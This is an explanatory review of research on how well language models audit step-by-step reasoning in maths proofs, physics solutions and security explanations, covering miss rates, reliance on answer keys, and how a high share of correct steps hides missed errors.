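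The second way was to run the auditor several times and take a majority vote on each step. The team drew 32 sets of verdicts from gpt-oss-20B at the low setting and simulated votes among 4 to 16 of them. Voting barely improved on a single run. Pandit and colleagues suggest that checking a proof is inherently sequential, so several quick checks can't replace a careful one.

Another reason is that a majority vote helps only with errors the auditor catches more often than not. If the auditor catches one error in 30% of its runs and another in 70%, a majority of 15 independent runs will catch the first only 5% of the time and the second 95% of the time. Voting therefore makes the auditor more consistent, but the losses on errors it usually misses can cancel the gains on errors it usually catches.

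### The model that wrote the solution

GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4 each wrote and audited solutions on Hard2Verify, so Pandit and colleagues could compare how they audited one another. All three caught errors most easily in solutions by Claude Sonnet 4, the weakest writer. GPT-5 and Gemini each caught a smaller share of the errors in Gemini's solutions than in the other writers' solutions. Gemini also passed 93% of the correct steps in its own solutions, compared with 85% in GPT-5's.

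These results fit the idea that stronger models make subtler mistakes, but at least part of the difference has a simpler explanation. Claude got the smallest share of steps right, and when a solution goes wrong early, many later steps build on the error. An auditor that finds the first mistake can flag the rest with little extra work. Separating the two explanations would require comparing only first errors, ideally on the same problems.

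Gemini also caught the fewest errors in its own solutions, which gives some reason to worry about models auditing their own work. But GPT-5 had the most trouble with Gemini's errors too, which suggests that the errors themselves were hard to catch. In the physics study by Yeadon and colleagues, two auditors came from the same families as models that had written solutions. Neither was consistently better or worse at catching errors from its own family, but the samples were too small to reveal a difference of less than about 20 percentage points.

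### Two very different results for GPT-5

GPT-5 looks like a poor auditor in another study, on much easier problems. Zhang, Fu and Jin (2026) tested GPT-4 and GPT-5 in *Is Mathematical Problem-Solving Expertise in Large Language Models Associated with Assessment Performance?* They used 800 problems with solutions from ProcessBench, half from GSM8K (grade-school mathematics) and half from MATH (competition problems). Each model solved every problem and, in a separate task, looked for the first wrong step in the benchmark's solution.

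The models correctly reported no error in 72.9% to 97.1% of clean solutions but located the error in only 4.7% to 10.0% of flawed ones. GPT-5's results on the two benchmarks are very hard to reconcile if both measure the same ability.

| GPT-5's task | Flawed solutions with the first error correctly named | Clean solutions passed |
|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 4.8% | 97.1% |
| MATH | 7.4% | 87.4% |
| Hard2Verify | 62.7% | 78.6% |

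The scoring rule doesn't explain the difference, because both studies counted a flag on the wrong step as a failure. Reasoning effort doesn't explain it either. Pandit and colleagues ran GPT-5 at its highest setting, but its step-level score was only about a tenth lower at the lowest setting. Moreover, Llama-3.3-70B, a much weaker model, scored 58.0 on ProcessBench, while GPT-5's combined scores in this study were 9.2 on GSM8K and 13.6 on MATH.

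A more likely cause is that the model and the benchmark number steps differently. ProcessBench counts steps from 0. In an example that Zhang and colleagues discuss, a solution says that sine is positive and cosine negative in the fourth quadrant, which is backwards. The benchmark labels this as step 2. GPT-4 quoted the same sentence and explained the mistake correctly, but called it step 3, so its answer counted as wrong. If GPT-4 was counting from 1, it had found the right step.

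If this happened often, it would produce the pattern in the table, because almost every correctly located error would count as a failure, while clean solutions, which are labeled −1, would be unaffected. Pandit and colleagues' prompt, by contrast, told the auditor that numbering started from 0 and gave an example of an error in step 0. Numbering may not be the only problem, since in a second example GPT-4 flagged a step well after the one the annotators had marked. Still, one shouldn't read 4.7% to 10.0% as the share of errors that these models notice.

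Zhang and colleagues also found that the models audited better on problems they could solve. On MATH, GPT-5's verdicts were right for 70.5% of the problems it solved and 24.6% of those it didn't. This gap could mean that auditing depends on mathematical skill, but it could also come from the mix of solutions. GPT-5 scored far better on clean solutions than on flawed ones, and easier problems tend to have more clean solutions. The gap would appear even if solving a problem didn't help GPT-5 audit, provided about four in five solutions were clean among the problems it solved and about one in five among the rest.

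The problem-solving scores are also odd. GPT-5 solved 97.4% of the GSM8K problems but only 30.5% of the MATH ones, yet Pandit and colleagues cite a score of over 96.5% for GPT-5 Pro on a harder competition, the 2024 American Invitational Mathematics Examination. The marking system may have rejected many correct answers.

### Physics solutions without an answer key

Yeadon and colleagues designed their physics study to test whether auditors check the reasoning or only the conclusion. They used only questions that needed no images, had one exact answer and required several reasoning steps. GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3.1 Pro wrote the solutions.

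The 237 traces fall into three groups: 130 with a right answer and no error, 83 with a wrong answer, and 24 with a right answer but an error in the reasoning. Eight models audited them. In the basic version of the test, the auditors were blind, meaning they saw the question and the trace but not the right answer. Each auditor reported whether the trace contained an error and, if so, which step contained the first one.

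| Auditor | Flawed traces flagged | Clean traces flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Fable 5 | 72.6% | 3.9% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 76.9% | 17.8% |
| Kimi K3 | 38.9% | 10.1% |
| Grok 4.3 | 42.6% | 16.3% |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 64.8% | 45.7% |
| Qwen-2.5-72B | 34.3% | 26.4% |
| Qwen3-32B | 67.6% | 62.0% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 97.2% | 92.2% |

On average, the blind auditors missed 38% of the flawed traces. They both flagged the trace and named the right step only 26% of the time. Even the best auditors missed about a quarter of the flawed traces, although they were far more selective than the weakest auditors.

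Some of the weaker auditors failed by flagging too much. DeepSeek-V4-Flash flagged 94.5% of all traces, including nearly all of the clean ones. It would rank first by errors caught. Its reported confidence that each trace contained an error was slightly worse than chance at separating flawed traces from clean ones, so requiring more confidence before a flag would not have made it useful. Llama-3.3-70B is an even more direct counterexample to the idea that weaker auditors pass too much, because it passed nearly everything on Hard2Verify but flagged almost half of the clean traces here.

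Weak auditors thus have trouble telling correct reasoning from incorrect, and can flag too few steps or too many. The prompt may influence which. Yeadon and colleagues asked for the first false step, which might suggest that there is one. Pandit and colleagues asked for a yes or no on each step. The two studies differ in too many other ways to show that the wording caused the difference.

Yeadon and colleagues also showed the auditors one step at a time, with later steps hidden, as if the audit were running while the model was still writing. The average auditor then missed 42% of the flawed traces and correctly identified the first flawed step in only 20%. This may be partly because the auditor couldn't see where the argument was going. It also had to judge every step separately, which gave it more chances to raise a false alarm on long traces.

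### Adding the right answer

In the next test, the prompt included the right answer, a statement that it was correct, and a warning that a solution can reach the right answer and still contain a false step. Average balanced accuracy, the mean of the share of flawed traces flagged and the share of clean traces passed, rose from 0.637 to 0.796.

Nearly all the improvement in catching errors came from traces with wrong answers, where the share that auditors flagged rose by 29.9 percentage points. On the 24 traces with a right answer but an error in the reasoning, the share flagged fell by 8.3 points, from about 52% to 44%. The 95% confidence interval for this change runs from a fall of 19.6 points to a rise of 3.0, so the answer may have made no difference on these traces, but there is no sign that it helped.

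Comparing the final answer with the key is enough to detect that something is wrong in the first group, but it doesn't help in the second. Flagging a trace only when its answer differed from the key, without reading any of the reasoning, would give a balanced accuracy of 0.888, better than any of the blind auditors achieved.

The answer key nearly eliminated the difference between strong and weak auditors on wrong-answer traces. Qwen3-32B, which was close to chance without the key, flagged 96% of these traces with it, compared with 99% for Fable 5. The auditors were better at noticing that an error existed than at finding it. With the key, they correctly identified the first error in 38% of flawed traces, up from 26%, but they also more often placed the flag after the first error. Yeadon and colleagues think the auditors may have worked backwards from the conclusion, though the experiment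 can't confirm this.

In another version, auditors gave a verdict before learning the answer and could revise it afterward. Of the traces they had initially passed, they then flagged 94% of those with wrong answers, but only 18% of the flawed ones with right answers.

The group of 24 is small, and most of its errors are less serious than the phrase "flawed argument" suggests. Eight occurred in an exploratory passage or were fixed later in the trace. Seven concerned side claims, and another seven were calculation errors that didn't affect the requested result. Only two were failures in the argument for the answer. In one of those, the model had to say whether a resonance frequency of a violin goes up or down when the player fits a mute. It argued that the amplitude goes down, and "down" happened to be right for the frequency too. The study therefore provides very little evidence about how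 well auditors find serious flaws behind right answers. The people and models that labelled the traces also had access to the right answers, so they may have missed some errors of this kind.

*SLMJury* (Laddha, Pradhan and Srivastava, 2026) tested how well 16 small models, each with at most 14 billion parameters, judge solutions when given the reference answer. The best reached almost 90% accuracy overall, and the top models scored 92% to 97% on mathematics. But a solution counted as correct whenever its final answer was right, so these figures measure how well the models match final answers to the reference.

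This may also explain why longer reasoning helped much less there than on Hard2Verify. On mathematics, verdicts of at most ten tokens (a few words) beat long reasoning for 8 of the 13 models that could do both. Laddha and colleagues also found that having three models vote added only 0.06 percentage points. An audit with an answer key can appear accurate with little computation because the key makes the task much easier.

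### Giving auditors the wrong answer

The comparison so far involves different traces, and the ones with wrong answers might contain more obvious errors. Yeadon and colleagues therefore ran a test with seven of the eight auditors, keeping the traces the same and changing only the answer key.

The first half of the test used 82 traces with wrong answers. The prompt presented each trace's own wrong answer as the known correct one. Auditors flagged these traces 65.9 percentage points less often than when they had the true answer, and 38.9 points less often than when they had no answer. The second gap shows that the false answer did more than remove the help that a true one provides.

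Auditors even passed errors they had already found. In 177 cases, an auditor working blind had identified exactly the right first error. Auditors passed only 2 of these traces when given the true answer, but 98 (55%) when given the false one.

The second half used 50 clean traces, and this time the prompt gave a wrong answer that another model had produced for the same question. Flags rose by 58.0 points. In 83% of the newly flagged cases, the auditor blamed a step in the middle of the reasoning instead of the conclusion. The auditor had passed the same arguments when given the true answers, even though its objections look like the result of checking those arguments.

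The false key also misled better auditors. It cut the share of flawed traces flagged by Fable 5 from 83% to 19%, and by Gemini 3.1 Pro from 84% to 27%. DeepSeek-V4-Flash was least affected, but only because it kept flagging nearly every trace.

Using the key this way isn't necessarily irrational, as Yeadon and colleagues point out, because a trace that reaches a correct answer is less likely to contain an error. But 16 of the 99 questions the team examined closely had reference answers that were incorrect or made no physical sense. A model that makes the same mistake as the answer key would benefit from the same effect, without anyone intending it.

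### Audits of security reasoning

A model can correctly report that code is vulnerable but give the wrong reason. Hu, Ahir and colleagues (2026), in *Correct Verdicts, Flawed Reasoning*, built a checker for such explanations. It covers faults such as use-after-free, in which a program uses memory it has already released. The model fills in a structured record of each variable, each operation and each change in the state of the memory. The checker compares the record with the source code and tests whether the parts agree. Most of its checks are fixed rules, but a few use a language model.

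Hu and colleagues compared the fixed checks with a language-model judge that read a free-form explanation and gave an overall verdict. They report that the judge missed 86.8% of the records in which the fixed checks found errors. In one record, a pointer is null (it refers to nothing) and the next step uses it to access memory, yet the record marks the rule against this as satisfied. The fixed checks caught the contradiction, but the judge praised the analysis for tracing all the relevant paths.

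The 86.8% figure needs some caution because the team measured it against its own checker, without human labels to show how many of the checker's flags were right. The checker also read structured records while the judge read prose, and a model may not make the same mistakes in both. The figure is hard to reconcile with another of the paper's results. Depending on the judge model, the checker and the judge both found errors in 20% to 38% of records and disagreed about another 55% to 72%. Even if every disagreement were an error that only the checker found, the judge would have missed at most 59% to 78% of the records that the checker flagged. The 86.8% may be a share of individual checks instead of whole records.

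When Hu and colleagues asked the same judge models to go through a list of possible errors, the models went from flagging too little to flagging too much. The checker found missing operations in 26% of records, while the judges reported them in 10% or 11% without the list and 76% to 97% with it. With or without the list, the judges rarely spotted verdicts that contradicted the rest of the explanation, reporting them in 5% of records or fewer, compared with the checker's 65%. Asking for more detail changed how often the judges flagged explanations but did not reliably make them better at finding errors.

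The checker found each type of error at almost the same rate whether the model's verdict on the code was right or wrong. An auditor that trusts explanations with correct verdicts would therefore accept many faulty ones.

### Weighing the explanations

Limited skill is probably the main reason for the misses on Hard2Verify. Pandit and colleagues found that critics ranked roughly in order of their ability to solve difficult mathematics, and that the same models audited better when they thought for longer. *Evaluating Research-Level Math Proofs via Strict Step-Level Verification* (2026), which tested a language-model auditor on 21 research-level proofs, also supports this explanation. It traces some failures to flawed proofs that presented false claims about unfamiliar mathematics in a rigorous style, and an auditor that doesn't know the subject has little besides style to judge by.

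But auditing is not quite the same skill as solving problems. *AdvancedMathBench* (2026), a set of tests on advanced proofs, found that the models best at writing proofs were not always the best at checking them. An auditor's performance also depends on its prompt. *Do We Need Frontier Models to Verify Mathematical Proofs?* (Naik, Shabadi and colleagues, 2026) compared four open models with two frontier ones on competition proofs that people had graded. The smaller models were at most about 10% less accurate, though up to 25% less consistent. Better prompts brought one of them, Qwen3.5-35B, level with Gemini 3.1 Pro. A poor result with a general prompt therefore doesn't prove that the model lacks the necessary mathematics.

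Pandit and colleagues report the more hopeful finding that models judge a larger share of steps correctly than they write correctly. They conclude that an auditor may not need to be as capable as the model it checks. However, this comparison is an easy test, because an auditor that passes every step already matches the writer's share of correct steps. Any auditor that catches more errors than it raises false alarms will exceed that share. Claude Sonnet 4 exceeded it while missing more than half of the wrong steps.

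The evidence that auditors miss more errors because the errors are subtler is weaker. Auditors caught fewer errors by stronger writers, but nobody has separated this effect from that of the number of steps that inherit an earlier mistake. Subtlety may also be hard to distinguish from auditors' limited skill, because whether an error is subtle depends on who is looking for it.

Auditors' reliance on the final answer has the best experimental support, because the swapped-answer test changed only the answer. However, the auditors in that test had an answer key, and those on Hard2Verify did not. Most of Hard2Verify's problems are also open-ended, so there was often no short answer to match.

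A related effect could still occur in proofs. A problem worded as "prove that" states the conclusion, and the auditor can safely assume it is true. Every attempted proof then ends with a correct conclusion, like a physics trace whose answer matches the key. If auditors treat this as evidence for the argument, they will be too lenient on proofs, which have no check other than the audit. One could test this by changing problems slightly so that the statements are false, and seeing whether auditors catch more errors when they know the conclusion is wrong.

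## How a high share of correct steps hides missed errors

When most steps are correct, most of an auditor's right verdicts are passes on correct steps, so the auditor can miss nearly every error and lose little accuracy. The size of this effect depends on the base rate of correct steps b, the auditor's miss rate m and its false-alarm rate f.

### The two formulas

A share b of all steps is correct, and the auditor passes 1 − f of them. The other 1 − b are wrong, and it flags 1 − m of them. Adding the two kinds of right verdict gives

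accuracy = b(1 − f) + (1 − b)(1 − m).

When 95% of steps are correct, an auditor that goes from catching no errors to catching all of them gains only 5 percentage points of accuracy. If it also starts flagging 6% of the correct steps, it loses 5.7 points, so its overall accuracy falls.

An auditor that passes every step raises no false alarms (f = 0) and misses every error (m = 1), so its accuracy equals b, the share of correct steps. To be more accurate, an auditor must catch more errors than it raises false alarms, so (1 − b)(1 − m) must be greater than bf. When 95% of steps are correct, they outnumber wrong steps by 19 to 1, so the auditor must be more than 19 times as likely to flag a wrong step as a correct one.

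The second formula concerns the steps that the auditor passes. These consist of b(1 − f) correct steps and (1 − b)m wrong ones, so

false omission rate = (1 − b)m / [b(1 − f) + (1 − b)m].

### Miss rate, number of misses and false omission rate

On Hard2Verify, where 58% of steps are correct, GPT-4.1 passed 98.24% of the correct steps and caught 14.10% of the wrong ones. GPT-5 passed 94.35% and caught 78.72%. Pandit and colleagues give these unrounded results in an appendix. The first row of the table is calculated from these rates, and the other rows show what would happen if both auditors kept the same rates on data with more correct steps.

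| Base rate | Accuracy, GPT-4.1 | Accuracy, GPT-5 | Misses per 1,000 steps, GPT-4.1 | Misses per 1,000 steps, GPT-5 | False omission rate, GPT-4.1 | False omission rate, GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 58% | 63.0% | 87.8% | 360 | 89 | 38.7% | 14.0% |
| 90% | 89.8% | 92.8% | 86 | 21 | 8.9% | 2.4% |
| 95% | 94.0% | 93.6% | 43 | 11 | 4.4% | 1.2% |
| 99% | 97.4% | 94.2% | 9 | 2 | 0.9% | 0.2% |

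The miss rate is the same in every row, 86% for GPT-4.1 and 21% for GPT-5, because it depends only on how the auditor judges wrong steps. The number of misses grows as the base rate falls, because there are more errors to miss. The false omission rate also depends on the base rate, and it is low for any auditor when nearly all steps are correct.

When most steps are correct, even a weak auditor can have a low false omission rate. At a 95% base rate, 4.4% of the steps that GPT-4.1 passes would be wrong, only slightly less than the 5% of all steps that are wrong. A pass multiplies the odds that a step is wrong by m / (1 − f), where m is the share of wrong steps the auditor passes and f is the share of correct steps it flags. This factor is 0.87 for GPT-4.1 and 0.23 for GPT-5.

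Someone deciding whether to rely on a passed step still needs the false omission rate, which gives the risk that the step is wrong. But to judge whether the audit would catch a particular serious error, they need the miss rate, which for GPT-4.1 is 86% no matter how many of the other steps are correct.

### When the weaker auditor ranks first

GPT-5 is 25 points more accurate than GPT-4.1 at the measured share of correct steps, but GPT-4.1 is slightly more accurate when 95% of steps are correct. In 1,000 steps at the 95% share, GPT-5 would catch about 32 more errors than GPT-4.1 and raise about 37 more false alarms. Accuracy counts a miss and a false alarm as equally bad, so GPT-5 scores lower even though it misses fewer errors.

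The accuracy ranking of two auditors flips when the ratio of correct to wrong steps equals the difference in their miss rates divided by the difference in their false-alarm rates. For GPT-4.1 and GPT-5, this ratio is 16.6 to 1, which means 94.3% of steps are correct. The exact crossing point is uncertain, because the half-point accuracy gap at 95% is smaller than the sampling error. At 99%, GPT-4.1 would lead by over three points.

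If 95% of steps were correct, both models would be less accurate than an auditor that approved everything. Of the 23 language-model critics that Pandit and colleagues tested, only o4-mini would be more accurate than that auditor. This older OpenAI model missed 48% of the errors, and its accuracy would be 95.2%. If 99% of steps were correct, none of the 23 would beat the always-pass auditor.

GPT-5 can still be a better auditor than GPT-4.1 when a high share of steps are correct. When 95% of steps are correct, GPT-5 is better if a missed error is just 15% worse than a false alarm. At 99%, a missed error would have to be about six times as bad as a false alarm, which may still be a reasonable assumption if an error could invalidate a whole proof.

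These calculations assume that the auditors' rates stay the same, but they would probably change at least slightly. Many wrong steps in Hard2Verify are wrong only because they build on an earlier error. Data with 95% correct steps would likely contain fewer of these, and if it came from easier problems, the errors might also be easier to catch. The false-alarm rate could change too. But a modest improvement in catching errors wouldn't help much, since errors account for only 5% of the verdicts.

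Newer auditors can have the same problem. Wang, Singh and colleagues (2026), in *Reasoning Jury*, tested more recent models on Hard2Verify, using a prompt that asks for a list of defects and the steps where they occur. Claude Opus 4.6 caught 62.5% of the wrong steps, and 81.7% of the steps it flagged were wrong. Together these figures imply a false-alarm rate of about 10%. Its accuracy on the benchmark works out at 78%, well above GPT-4.1's 63%. At a 95% base rate it would be 88%, well below GPT-4.1's 94%, and only about a quarter of its flags would fall on wrong steps. The two would tie at a base rate of about 85%. (The prompts differed, so this is a comparison of two audit set-ups as much as of two models.)

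### The same effect in experiments on correction

An older experiment shows how the mix of traces can determine which method looks best. For *LLMs cannot find reasoning errors, but can correct them* (2023), Tyen, Mansoor and colleagues collected traces on simple tasks such as sorting words alphabetically. They chose mostly traces with wrong answers so that their human annotators would find as many errors as possible in the time available. About nine in ten of the traces they used to compare auditors contained a mistake.

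Tyen and colleagues asked models to locate the first mistake in a reasoning trace, either by giving one verdict on the whole trace or by reasoning about each step separately. GPT-4 scored 39.8% overall with the single verdict and 43.4% with the step-by-step method. But the models were considerably less accurate on clean traces, those without mistakes, when they used the step-by-step method. Tyen and colleagues point out that this method's overall score looks better because clean traces were so rare in the sample. On ordinary traces with few mistakes, the single verdict might well have scored higher.

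The mix of right and wrong answers also matters when someone acts on the verdicts. In a second experiment, the team gave a model the true location of the first mistake and had it rewrite the trace from there. On a task about tracking shuffled objects, this turned 43.9% of the wrong answers into right ones and 6.7% of the right answers into wrong ones. At these rates, a model that started with 50% of its answers right would rise to 68.6%, and one that started at 99% would fall to 92.8%. Accuracy would stay the same if the model started at about 87%.

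The drop from 99% is probably an overestimate. The model rewrote a trace only if it contained a mistake, so a right answer could become wrong only if the reasoning behind it was flawed. A model with 99% accuracy would presumably have fewer such traces. The 6.7% also comes from just three of 45 traces.

### Whether checking is easier than solving

The accuracy formula also shows why Pandit and colleagues' comparison of checking with solving is such weak evidence about missed errors. Each of the three models that wrote the proofs audited its own proofs. On all but a few problems, it judged a larger share of steps correctly than it had written correctly.

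For each proof, the share of steps written correctly is the base rate b, and the share of steps the auditor judges correctly is its accuracy. An auditor that passes every step is right only about the correct steps, so its accuracy would equal b on every proof.

On Hard2Verify as a whole, 22 of the 23 critics have an accuracy above 58%, the share of steps that the writers got right. One of them, Llama-3.3-70B, has an accuracy of 61% although it missed 90% of the errors. Comparing a critic's accuracy with the writers' share of correct steps therefore makes checking look easier than solving, even for critics that did almost no useful checking.

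An auditor's chance of winning the comparison also depends heavily on how many of the proof's steps are correct. If every step is correct, the auditor can at best tie, and a single false alarm puts it behind, whereas if every step is wrong, catching one error puts it ahead. The few problems on which checking looked harder may therefore include some that the model solved perfectly.

The share of steps judged correctly and the share written correctly also measure different things. Judging a step means choosing between two verdicts, so random guessing would be right half the time, but it could not produce half the steps of an olympiad proof. A fairer test would require the same outcome from both tasks.

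On 181 mathematics problems, *Variation in Verification* (2025) compared GPT-4o solving the problems itself with GPT-4o checking solutions by a much smaller model, Qwen3-4B. Both arrangements reached the same rate of correct answers, but GPT-4o used 193 tokens per prompt as a checker and 483 as a solver. The result concerns final answers, so it doesn't show how many flawed steps GPT-4o missed.

Theory doesn't settle whether checking is generally easier than solving. As *Answer Matching Outperforms Multiple Choice for Language Model Evaluation* (2025) explains, a problem with a unique answer can't be harder to check than to solve, because anyone who can solve it can check an answer by comparing it with their own. When a problem has many acceptable answers, solving it may be easier than checking an answer. For example, drawing two networks with different structures is easy, since one can give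 them different numbers of links, but deciding whether two given networks have the same structure can be much harder. Proofs are somewhat similar, because a writer needs only one valid route, while an auditor has to assess whichever route the writer took.

The name for this difference, the "generation-verification gap", adds to the confusion because papers use it in different senses. *The Future of Facts* (2026) distinguishes at least three phenomena that go by this name, including the gap between recalling a fact and recognising it, and the gap between finding a solution to a computational problem and checking one. In all of them, models are better at verifying than at generating. *Shrinking the Generation-Verification Gap with Weak Verifiers* (2025) uses the term for something close to the opposite. It measures how often a model produces a right answer among several attempts, minus how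 often the verifier selects one, so a large gap means that the verifier is performing poorly.

### From steps to whole traces

An audit often has to judge the whole trace, and it usually flags the trace if it has flagged any step. Missed errors can be much more visible at this level. Only 42 of the 200 Hard2Verify proofs are entirely correct, so the always-pass auditor's accuracy falls from 58% by step to 21% by proof. GPT-4.1's accuracy falls from 63% to 36.5%, much worse than the 79% from flagging every proof. GPT-5's accuracy rises from 88% to 92%.

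As traces get longer, however, false alarms hide misses in another way. Suppose an auditor judges each step independently and flags a fraction f = 2% of correct steps. It passes a clean trace of n steps with probability (1 − f)ⁿ, the same kind of calculation as pⁿ for the writer's errors. It therefore passes a clean 40-step trace only about 45% of the time (0.98⁴⁰).

Now suppose one of the 40 steps is wrong and the auditor catches such errors 30% of the time. The auditor passes the trace only if it misses the error and raises no false alarm on the other 39 steps. The chance of this is 0.7 × 0.98³⁹, or 32%, so the auditor flags the trace 68% of the time. In more than half of those cases, it misses the error and flags only correct steps.

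The table gives the results for three lengths. The last column assumes that the error is equally likely to be at any position.

| Steps in the trace | Clean traces flagged | Traces with one error flagged | Traces with one error where the first flag is on the error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 18% | 42% | 27% |
| 40 | 55% | 68% | 21% |
| 100 | 87% | 91% | 13% |

The auditor misses 70% of errors at every trace length, but the miss rate for whole traces seems to improve from 58% to 9% as traces get longer. At 100 steps, a flag is little evidence that a trace contains an error. Anyone who starts a repair at the first flagged step will usually start in the wrong place.

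Real traces may contain several errors, so the auditor's chance of success depends on whether it has to find one or all of them. If a trace has k errors and the auditor misses each one independently with probability m, it finds at least one with probability 1 − mᵏ and all of them with probability (1 − m)ᵏ. The flawed proofs in Hard2Verify contain about five wrong steps each. At GPT-5's miss rate, an auditor would almost certainly find at least one of five errors but find all five only 30% of the time. *Pseudo-Formalization for Automatic Proof Verification* (2026) therefore reports the share of proofs in which its auditor finds every error, alongside its scores for steps and whole proofs.

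In *A Closer Look at the Self-Verification Abilities of Large Language Models*, Hong, Zhang and colleagues (2023) tested models on 4,640 single inferences, half of them fallacious. The best model, GPT-4, scored 87.7%. They gave an early warning about length: performance on a long argument could be the product of performance on each step, and so could fall exponentially as steps are added. By that calculation, a model with 87.7% accuracy per step would have a 27% chance of judging ten steps in a row correctly.

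That product is too strict a measure of a whole-trace audit, because an auditor can misjudge several steps and still correctly report that the trace contains an error. The 87.7% also comes from a balanced set. For a long argument with mostly valid steps, the relevant number is the share of correct steps the auditor passes, which could be higher or lower than its overall accuracy.

### How independent the verdicts are

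Hard2Verify allows a rough check of the independence assumption, because Pandit and colleagues derived their whole-proof verdicts from the verdicts on steps. The "expected" columns below assume that verdicts are independent, that each clean proof has 9.3 steps (the average for all proofs) and that each flawed proof has 4.9 errors (the average for flawed proofs). The expected flags on flawed proofs leave out false alarms, which would raise the figures.

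| Auditor | Clean proofs passed, expected | Clean proofs passed, actual | Flawed proofs flagged, expected | Flawed proofs flagged, actual |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 58% | 86% | over 99% | 94% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 31% | 81% | over 99% | 91% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 79% | 98% | 94% | 59% |
| GPT-4.1 | 85% | 98% | 53% | 20% |

All four auditors passed far more clean proofs than they would have if false alarms fell independently on correct steps. GPT-5 raised 61 false alarms but flagged only 6 of the 42 clean proofs. False alarms probably cluster in flawed proofs, because an auditor that has found a real error may also flag later steps that don't depend on it, or a correct step just before it. Differences in length can't plausibly explain the pattern, since clean proofs would have to average fewer than three steps to give GPT-5's result.

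Misses also tend to cluster within the same proof. Claude Sonnet 4 caught 44% of wrong steps, and flawed proofs had about five wrong steps on average. If its misses were independent, it should have flagged nearly all of the flawed proofs, but it flagged only 59%. Part of the gap may arise because some proofs have only one or two errors while others have many. The main reason, though, is probably that an auditor that accepts an error usually accepts the steps built on it.

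The calculation for 40 steps therefore probably exaggerates how fast false alarms accumulate when the auditor reads the whole proof and gives all its verdicts together. It also overstates how much extra errors help the auditor notice that something is wrong. Five wrong steps may give it only one or two separate chances to do so.

### Auditing one step at a time

Verdicts might be more independent if the auditor judges each step in a separate call. Tyen and colleagues found that their step-by-step method was less accurate on traces without mistakes. They suggest that because each call has some chance of reporting a mistake, more calls make at least one false report more likely.

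Yeadon and colleagues also used separate calls to show auditors one step at a time, and they counted a flag on any step as a flag on the trace. These auditors did somewhat worse than blind auditors that read the whole trace.

| Average over eight auditors | Whole trace | One step at a time |
|---|---|---|
| Balanced accuracy | 0.637 | 0.614 |
| Flawed traces missed | 38.3% | 42.2% |
| First error correctly located | 26.1% | 19.6% |

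The auditors missed more flawed traces, and the averages imply that they flagged about 35% of clean traces under both methods. Accumulated false alarms alone should have led them to flag more clean traces and miss fewer flawed ones.

The wording of the question may be one reason. The step-by-step prompt told the auditor to assume that earlier steps had already been checked and to decide whether the current step introduced the first error. This may have made the auditor less likely to flag any given step, by enough to offset the larger number of chances to flag one. Hiding the conclusion may also have contributed, and the experiment can't separate these effects.

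The average also hides large differences between auditors. Fable 5 flagged 3.3% of clean traces when it judged one step at a time, while DeepSeek-V4-Flash flagged about 82%. If clean traces had around ten steps and the verdicts were independent, the false-alarm rates per step would be about 0.3% and 16%. At the same rates, on 40-step traces, Fable 5 would still pass roughly 87% of clean traces, but DeepSeek-V4-Flash would pass about one in a thousand.

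## How a high share of correct steps makes auditors more lenient

The calculations so far held each auditor's miss rate fixed as the base rate of correct steps changed, but a high base rate can raise the miss rate. An auditor that expects few errors has good reason to require more evidence before flagging one, and it will then miss more of the errors that do occur.

### Evidence and threshold

Signal detection theory separates an auditor's skill from its readiness to flag steps. It assumes that every step gives the auditor some amount of evidence of error. Wrong steps give more on average, but a valid step with an unusual substitution can look suspicious, and a wrong step can look routine. The auditor flags a step when the evidence exceeds its threshold.

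In the standard version, the evidence from correct steps and the evidence from wrong steps follow normal distributions with the same spread. The distance between their averages, in standard deviations, is the auditor's sensitivity, d′ ("d-prime"). If d′ is 0, the auditor can't tell wrong steps from correct ones. If d′ is 2 and the threshold for flagging a step is halfway between the averages, the auditor misses 16% of wrong steps and flags 16% of correct ones. Raising the threshold reduces false alarms and increases misses but leaves d′ unchanged.

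*Sensitivity or Criterion?* (2026), which applies the theory to language models, gives the formulas for recovering both quantities from an auditor's results. With m for the miss rate and f for the false-alarm rate, they are

d′ = z(1 − m) − z(f)

c = −½ [z(1 − m) + z(f)]

where z converts a share into standard deviations on the normal curve. The criterion c is the distance of the threshold from the midpoint between the two averages. Psychologists call an observer with a positive c "conservative", but in an audit a positive c means leniency towards the reasoning.

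Auditors who differed only in their thresholds would always have more false alarms if they had fewer misses, while differences in skill alone would make both rates rise or fall together. *AutoMonitor-Bench* (2026), which tests language models as monitors of misbehavior, found a correlation of −0.54 between the two rates. Differences in threshold therefore seem to matter, though many monitors were worse than others on both rates. Signal detection theory can be useful here even if it doesn't describe what happens inside a model. *LLMs as Signal Detectors* (2026) uses it only to split performance into parts.

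### The threshold that maximises accuracy

Let the evidence from correct steps have an average of 0 and the evidence from wrong steps an average of d′, and call the threshold t. If Φ(x) is the share of a standard normal distribution below x, the false-alarm rate is 1 − Φ(t) and the miss rate is Φ(t − d′). With a share b of steps correct, the accuracy formula becomes

accuracy = bΦ(t) + (1 − b)[1 − Φ(t − d′)].

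Raising t slightly removes false alarms at a rate of bφ(t) and adds misses at a rate of (1 − b)φ(t − d′), where φ is the height of the normal curve. Accuracy peaks where the two rates are equal:

φ(t − d′) / φ(t) = b / (1 − b).

The left side is how many times likelier that amount of evidence is to come from a wrong step than from a correct one. At a 95% base rate, the auditor should flag a step only if the evidence is more than 19 times likelier under an error. The left side equals exp(d′t − d′²/2), so taking logarithms gives the best threshold:

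t = d′/2 + ln[b / (1 − b)] / d′.

The table shows the results for d′ = 2.

| Base rate of correct steps | Best threshold | Accuracy | Miss rate | False-alarm rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1.00 | 84.1% | 15.9% | 15.9% |
| 95% | 2.47 | 96.0% | 68.2% | 0.7% |
| 99% | 3.30 | 99.0% | 90.3% | 0.05% |

The auditor's skill is the same in every row, but its miss rate rises from about 16% to about 90%. When 99% of steps are correct, it is only about 0.05 percentage points more accurate than an auditor that passes everything. If it had kept its threshold at 1, it would miss 16% of errors, but its accuracy would be 84% whatever the share of correct steps. Anyone who picks a threshold, a prompt or a model for its accuracy on mostly correct steps is therefore likely to pick a lenient one.

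The effect is stronger for auditors that are worse at telling errors from correct steps (lower d′). When 95% of steps are correct, an auditor using the most accurate threshold misses 30% of errors if its d′ is 3 and over 99% if its d′ is 1.

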